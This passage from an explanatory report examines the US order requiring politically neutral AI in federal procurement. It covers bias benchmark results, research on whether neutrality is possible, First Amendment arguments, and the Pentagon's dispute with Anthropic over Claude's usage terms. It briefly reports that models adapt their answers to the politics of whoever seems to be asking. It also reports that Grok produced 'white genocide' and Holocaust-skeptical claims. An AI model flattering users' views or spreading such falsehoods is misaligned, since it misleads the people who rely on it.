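| Model | Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs | Consistency of framing | Left-only answers in the Post's test |
|---|---|---|---|
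| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 40% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini score almost the same on the first two measures but are 73 points apart on the third. These results are consistent because Anthropic's pairs mostly test whether a model will help either side when asked, while the Post's questions test which side it presents when the user has not chosen one. GPT-5.5 did well on the paired requests but usually gave the left's case on the Post's questions, where it had only 30 words. Grok 4.3 did worst on the paired requests but gave fewer left-only answers than GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek.

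The format of the answer can matter as much as the question, because a model can lean left when it has to choose a position and remain balanced when it can answer freely. When Törnberg and Schimmel gave GPT-4o the Political Compass Test, which asks people to agree or disagree with political statements, it scored about 1.1 points left of center on a scale running 2 points each way. Fisher and colleagues turned 40 of that test's statements into open questions, added others, and found that GPT-4o presented several reasonable viewpoints 99.3% of the time. GPT-4o also graded the responses, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

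A score near the center can also be misleading. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) hypothesizes that very small models often score there because they barely respond to what the statements mean, rather than because they are moderate.

Finally, whoever writes the pairs has to decide which topics count as equivalent. Phan and colleagues treat Islam as a left-coded topic and Christianity as a right-coded one. That fits a pattern in American politics, but many Muslims and Christians would reject it. A different pairing could produce a different score.

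### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be fully neutral, for three main reasons. First, every way of responding takes a position, because the middle of the spectrum is itself a political view and silence tends to favor whichever side is already stronger. Second, nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. Third, models learn from text and ratings produced by biased people, and their answers vary at random, so a model that is balanced on average can still be slanted in a particular conversation.

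The first argument proves less than it seems to. A referee who values fair play can still favor neither team. Fisher and colleagues similarly concede that certain forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept underlying values such as tolerance. They also follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, so one model can be more neutral than another even if none is perfectly neutral.

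Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding it for substantive answers and for framing that fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. Its consistency of framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs rose from 82% to 98%. They conclude that political bias in LLMs is "tractable". But another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the examples that defined the midpoint, so any slant in them would carry over to the trained model. The experiment shows that developers can bring a model much closer to a chosen standard, but not that the standard itself is neutral.

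Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, each with a drawback. Refusing political questions is safe but unhelpful. Presenting every reasonable view is fair, but it can make answers long and give weak claims too much credit. Treating all users alike is consistent but rules out personalization. Mirroring each user's politics personalizes answers but makes them inconsistent across users, and it may reinforce what people already believe. Labeling a slanted answer, or publishing a model's known biases, resembles the order's exception for judgments that users can readily access, though a label does not remove the slant. Another approach is to rely on a variety of models with different leanings, which no single contract can provide.

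The order's sentence about models doesn't allow for approximate neutrality. If Fisher and colleagues are right, no product literally satisfies it, and an agency has to decide how close to neutral a product must be.

### Slant that nobody intended

Much of the slant probably enters before a developer makes any political decision. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) measured perplexity, or how hard a text is for a model to predict. Across ten LLMs and 37 languages, perplexity was higher for texts from far-right and nationalist parties than for texts from social-democratic ones. The results were very similar before and after instruction-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. This suggests that the difference comes from pretraining, when the model learns from an enormous collection of text. A model that predicts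 a party's language poorly is not necessarily hostile to the party's views, but perplexity also tracked the quality of the models' translations, so the difference has practical effects.

Later training can also add a slant. The people who rate sample answers tend to prefer ones that match their own political views, which may help explain why models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking.

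Arya is perhaps the clearest sign that a model can be slanted without its developer intending it. Gab says it built the model with "conservative principles", yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times more often than right-leaning ones in the Post's test, though the sample was small and the answers were short. Grok may be a mixed case. It often gave left-leaning answers even though Elon Musk promoted it as anti-woke, but on trans rights it took an exclusively right-leaning position that matched Musk's own. The Decoder sees this as a sign of deliberate intervention, which is plausible, but the answers alone cannot prove it.

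The order only forbids developers from "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments. A test can show that a model's answers are slanted, but not why. To establish intent, an agency would need other evidence, such as system prompts, instructions to raters or records of how the company chose its training data. A good score doesn't rule out intent either, since a developer could deliberately slant the model's answers on a topic that the test omits.

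Correcting an accidental slant is always deliberate. A company that trains its model toward the center has to decide where the center is on each issue, and Phan and colleagues caution that the midpoint is not necessarily the consensus view. Someone who disagrees with the company's choice could call it an intentionally encoded ideological judgment. Under a literal reading of the developer's duty, a company may be safer leaving the accidental slant alone than correcting it.

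## Legal and political arguments over the principle

Most leading chatbots lean left on many political questions, and the principle's defenders are responding to that tendency. Critics mostly object to the remedy, arguing that it favors one side, violates the First Amendment, changes the models that people outside government use, and gives officials a pretext for punishing companies they dislike.

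### The case for the principle

Defenders of the order argue that the government can specify what software it buys, as buyers usually can. An agency that hires a translator, for example, may insist on a faithful translation whatever the translator's opinions. Trump promised that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality", according to Jewish World Review.

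The argument for neutrality is strongest for chatbots that serve the public. People who use a benefits agency's chatbot cannot switch to a rival agency, and taxpayers of every party fund the chatbot. Federal law already restricts partisan activity by government employees at work, so it would be strange to let agencies use software that promotes a party or candidate.

According to Axios, Sacks told reporters on the day of the signing that GSA would write contract language that held models to "a standard of truthfulness" and did not let ideological bias override it. That is a more modest policy than the order sets out, and it is close to what GSA's final clause requires.

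Christopher Rufo, the conservative activist who helped Sacks define "woke AI", makes a more ambitious case in City Journal. He argues that every AI company has to build some values into its models, and cites the "constitution" that Anthropic publishes for Claude. He concludes that the government should use its purchasing power to influence which values companies choose. This fits awkwardly with neutrality, because if every model must have values, the government is choosing among them, and Americans disagree about Rufo's preferred standard, "America's national interest".

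Chilson defends the order by arguing that it requires little of companies. According to The Star, he called its disclosure rule "pretty light touch" and rejected the comparison with China, arguing that nothing in the order says companies "have to produce or cannot produce certain types of output". But the order's sentence about models restricts outputs, and the Energy Department's later clause restricts them further.

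### Whether the principle takes a side

The order's only example of an ideological dogma is DEI, which the right opposes, and one of the right's best-known anti-DEI campaigners helped to define it. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, concluded that the order would make companies "conform to the administration's ideology".

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as ideology. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told the Associated Press that there is "no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works for everyone. Google said its image tool had overcorrected for the technology's tendency to favor lighter skin. Under the order, such a correction counts as "manipulation of racial or sexual representation". The order does not describe leaving the original tendency in place as ideological, though that also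 affects who appears in the pictures.

The best reply is that DEI is only an example. The ban on encoding partisan judgments applies equally to a company that slants its model to the right, and a government may reasonably name the kind of bias it has seen most often. This is a good defense of the wording, but the order did not need the example, since the principle still made sense when Vought's memo left it out. Naming only DEI also signals to contracting officers which kind of bias to look for.

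The reply depends on officials applying the rule to both sides, and Grok is the obvious test of whether they do. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) describes a complaint in which civil-society groups told OMB that Grok violated the order. They cited Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent skepticism about the Holocaust's death toll. The administration kept expanding Grok's use, including on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform for more than three million military and civilian personnel.

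Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, joined the complaint. Agencies may also have had unpublished reasons for keeping Grok. xAI could argue that nobody intended those outputs, and the developer's duty would not cover unintended ones. But Google could say the same about Gemini's answer on misgendering, which the order presents as a reason for the principle.

### The First Amendment

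The order is not clearly unconstitutional, although Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it "patently unconstitutional" on the day Trump signed it. Markey (2025) wrote to the heads of companies including Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, urging them to fight the order.

A company challenging the order would first have to show that the order affects its speech. Courts have not settled whether text a model generates counts as its developer's speech. The instructions a developer writes for the model look more like editorial choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' decisions about which posts to show in their main feeds as expression.

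The central objection is that the principle discriminates by viewpoint, favoring or penalizing speech because of the opinion it expresses. Courts nearly always strike down such discrimination when the government regulates private speakers. A law that forbade commercial chatbots to endorse the idea of systemic racism would almost certainly fail. The rule can also apply to public funding. In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a university that paid to print student publications could not refuse to pay for a Christian one because of its religious viewpoint.

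The government has much more latitude when it pays for speech to serve its own purposes. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that barred federally funded family-planning projects from counseling patients about abortion, though grantees could still offer that counseling in separate programs with other money. Vagueness is also less of a problem when the government awards funding. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Court let the agency consider "decency" when awarding grants, although a standard that vague might be unacceptable in a criminal law.

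The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits that latitude by barring the government from using a benefit to control speech that it could not regulate directly. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down Congress's requirement that groups taking federal money to fight HIV/AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it governed what the groups professed even outside the funded program. When Trump signed the order, Axios reported, the Center for Democracy & Technology similarly said that the government cannot use its spending to control contractors' speech outside the scope of the contract.

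The order seems to fall mostly on the safe side of that line. The principle covers the model an agency buys, and the company may sell a different one to everyone else, much as the clinics in *Rust* could run separate programs. This defense is weaker where separation is impractical. A company can cheaply write a second system prompt for government customers, but training a second model may cost far too much. If an agency objected to a company's training choices, the company might have to change its commercial product to keep the contract. A court would then find it harder to treat the rule as a product specification.

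A company would have a better case if an agency punished it for something it said outside the contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a trash hauler lost a county contract after criticizing the county's board. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from this kind of retaliation, but that courts must weigh their free speech interests against the government's interests as a customer. It left open whether companies bidding for their first contract have the same protection.

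No company appears to have sued over the order itself. The order's disclaimer of enforceable rights would not prevent a constitutional claim, but a vendor has little reason to sue the government, a customer it wants to keep, while it can comply by handing over documents.

### Effects on models sold to the public

Rufo sees the order's influence on the wider market as an advantage, writing that federal contracting requirements will "profoundly influence the future of artificial intelligence". Critics fear the same effect. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, predicted in a story carried by The Star that leading labs would end up "just changing their speech to meet the political requirements of the moment". Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations, suggested instead that companies might offer the government separate "anti-woke" chatbots with fewer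 safeguards, according to Michigan Public (2025).

There is little evidence that companies have changed their public models because of the order. The day after the signing, OpenAI said that its existing work on objectivity made ChatGPT consistent with the order. OpenAI and Anthropic published their bias tests within the next four months, but a company can publish a test without changing its model. Meta and X loosened their moderation of social media posts earlier in Trump's second term, before the order, so the order cannot have caused that change, though political pressure may have encouraged it.

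The Washington Post's results, from almost a year after the order, count against a large shift to the right. They don't rule out a smaller one, because the Post did not run the same questions on the models of early 2025. Researchers would also need to compare government versions with public ones, but Hickok points out that the public cannot see what government versions companies may have supplied or how agencies tested them.

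Defenders can reply that users benefit if companies make their chatbots more even-handed. Government purchasing often influences private markets, and few people object when the government's security requirements improve commercial software. But it is much easier to agree on what makes software secure than on where the political center lies.

### Use against disfavored vendors

The Center for Democracy & Technology warned in July 2025 that officials could "weaponize" an "impossible, vague standard". Some on the right are also concerned about enforceability. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considers neutrality a worthy goal that does not translate into "concrete, easily enforced public policies".

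Some officials have objected to particular chatbot answers. In 2025, Missouri's attorney general wrote to AI companies about chatbots that ranked Trump last among recent presidents, according to Brookings. Those letters came from a state and did not rely on the order, but a federal official with a similar complaint could now call the ranking a breach of neutrality.

The procedural rules give vendors some protection. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the OMB memo bans no particular model and mostly requires documents. The order gives a vendor a reasonable period to fix a violation before the vendor owes decommissioning costs. These protections help a company that already has a contract much more than one that an agency quietly passes over, especially since agencies weigh many factors when they choose a supplier.

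### The dispute with Anthropic

The administration's conflict with Anthropic in 2026 was about what the military could do with Claude, but it can look like this fear coming true. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Rufo had written in July 2025 that many people considered its AI the most left-wing.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion. Trump then directed every federal agency to stop using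 Claude. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that its use in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk".

None of these measures appears to have been based on the neutrality principle. Hegseth made his determination under a 2018 procurement security law. In an April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington said that a refusal by Anthropic had prompted the determination. In his January memo, Hegseth had also told the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning", but that was a separate demand.

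The government came closest to the principle in court, where it argued that Anthropic might build in undisclosed guardrails to carry out the company's "private view of morality", in the words of Lawfare's summary. The order is similarly directed against judgments that a developer hides from users. But the government's stated worry was that such guardrails could endanger soldiers and civilians, and the two restrictions that started the dispute were disclosed to the department in Anthropic's terms.

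Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. On August 27, District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing it, according to Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press. Lin had earlier blocked Trump's directive to the agencies, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports. But on September 25, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Hegseth's determination under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that law or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

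On October 13, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing. The full court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems unless the full court takes the case and reverses the panel.

The dispute is a warning to other vendors about the government's purchasing power in general, because the administration used a stronger measure than the neutrality principle. Lin's ruling suggests that a company can win if the record shows retaliation for its speech. The appeals court's ruling shows how much judges may defer to the government when it cites national security, though an agency would struggle to call a slanted answer about tax policy a supply chain risk.

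### The enforcement record

No agency appears to have publicly refused or ended a contract under the neutrality principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government a model that "isn't truth seeking and accurate" are "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote that, as of late March 2026, the administration had imposed no such repercussions.

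The principle may have had an effect even though there are no public cases. An agency could reject a bidder without mentioning neutrality, or a vendor could change a system prompt after a private complaint. Under the OMB memo, users can send complaints directly to the vendor, so many disputes may never become public.

Timing also helps explain the record. Most of the leading developers already had federal contracts when OMB issued its memo, and agencies had to amend those only where practicable. xAI's 18-month agreement, signed in September 2025, supplies Grok for 42 cents per agency, so withholding payment would put little pressure on the company. If GSA's final clause applied to such an order, its 25% cap would limit the vendor's decommissioning costs to about 10 cents.
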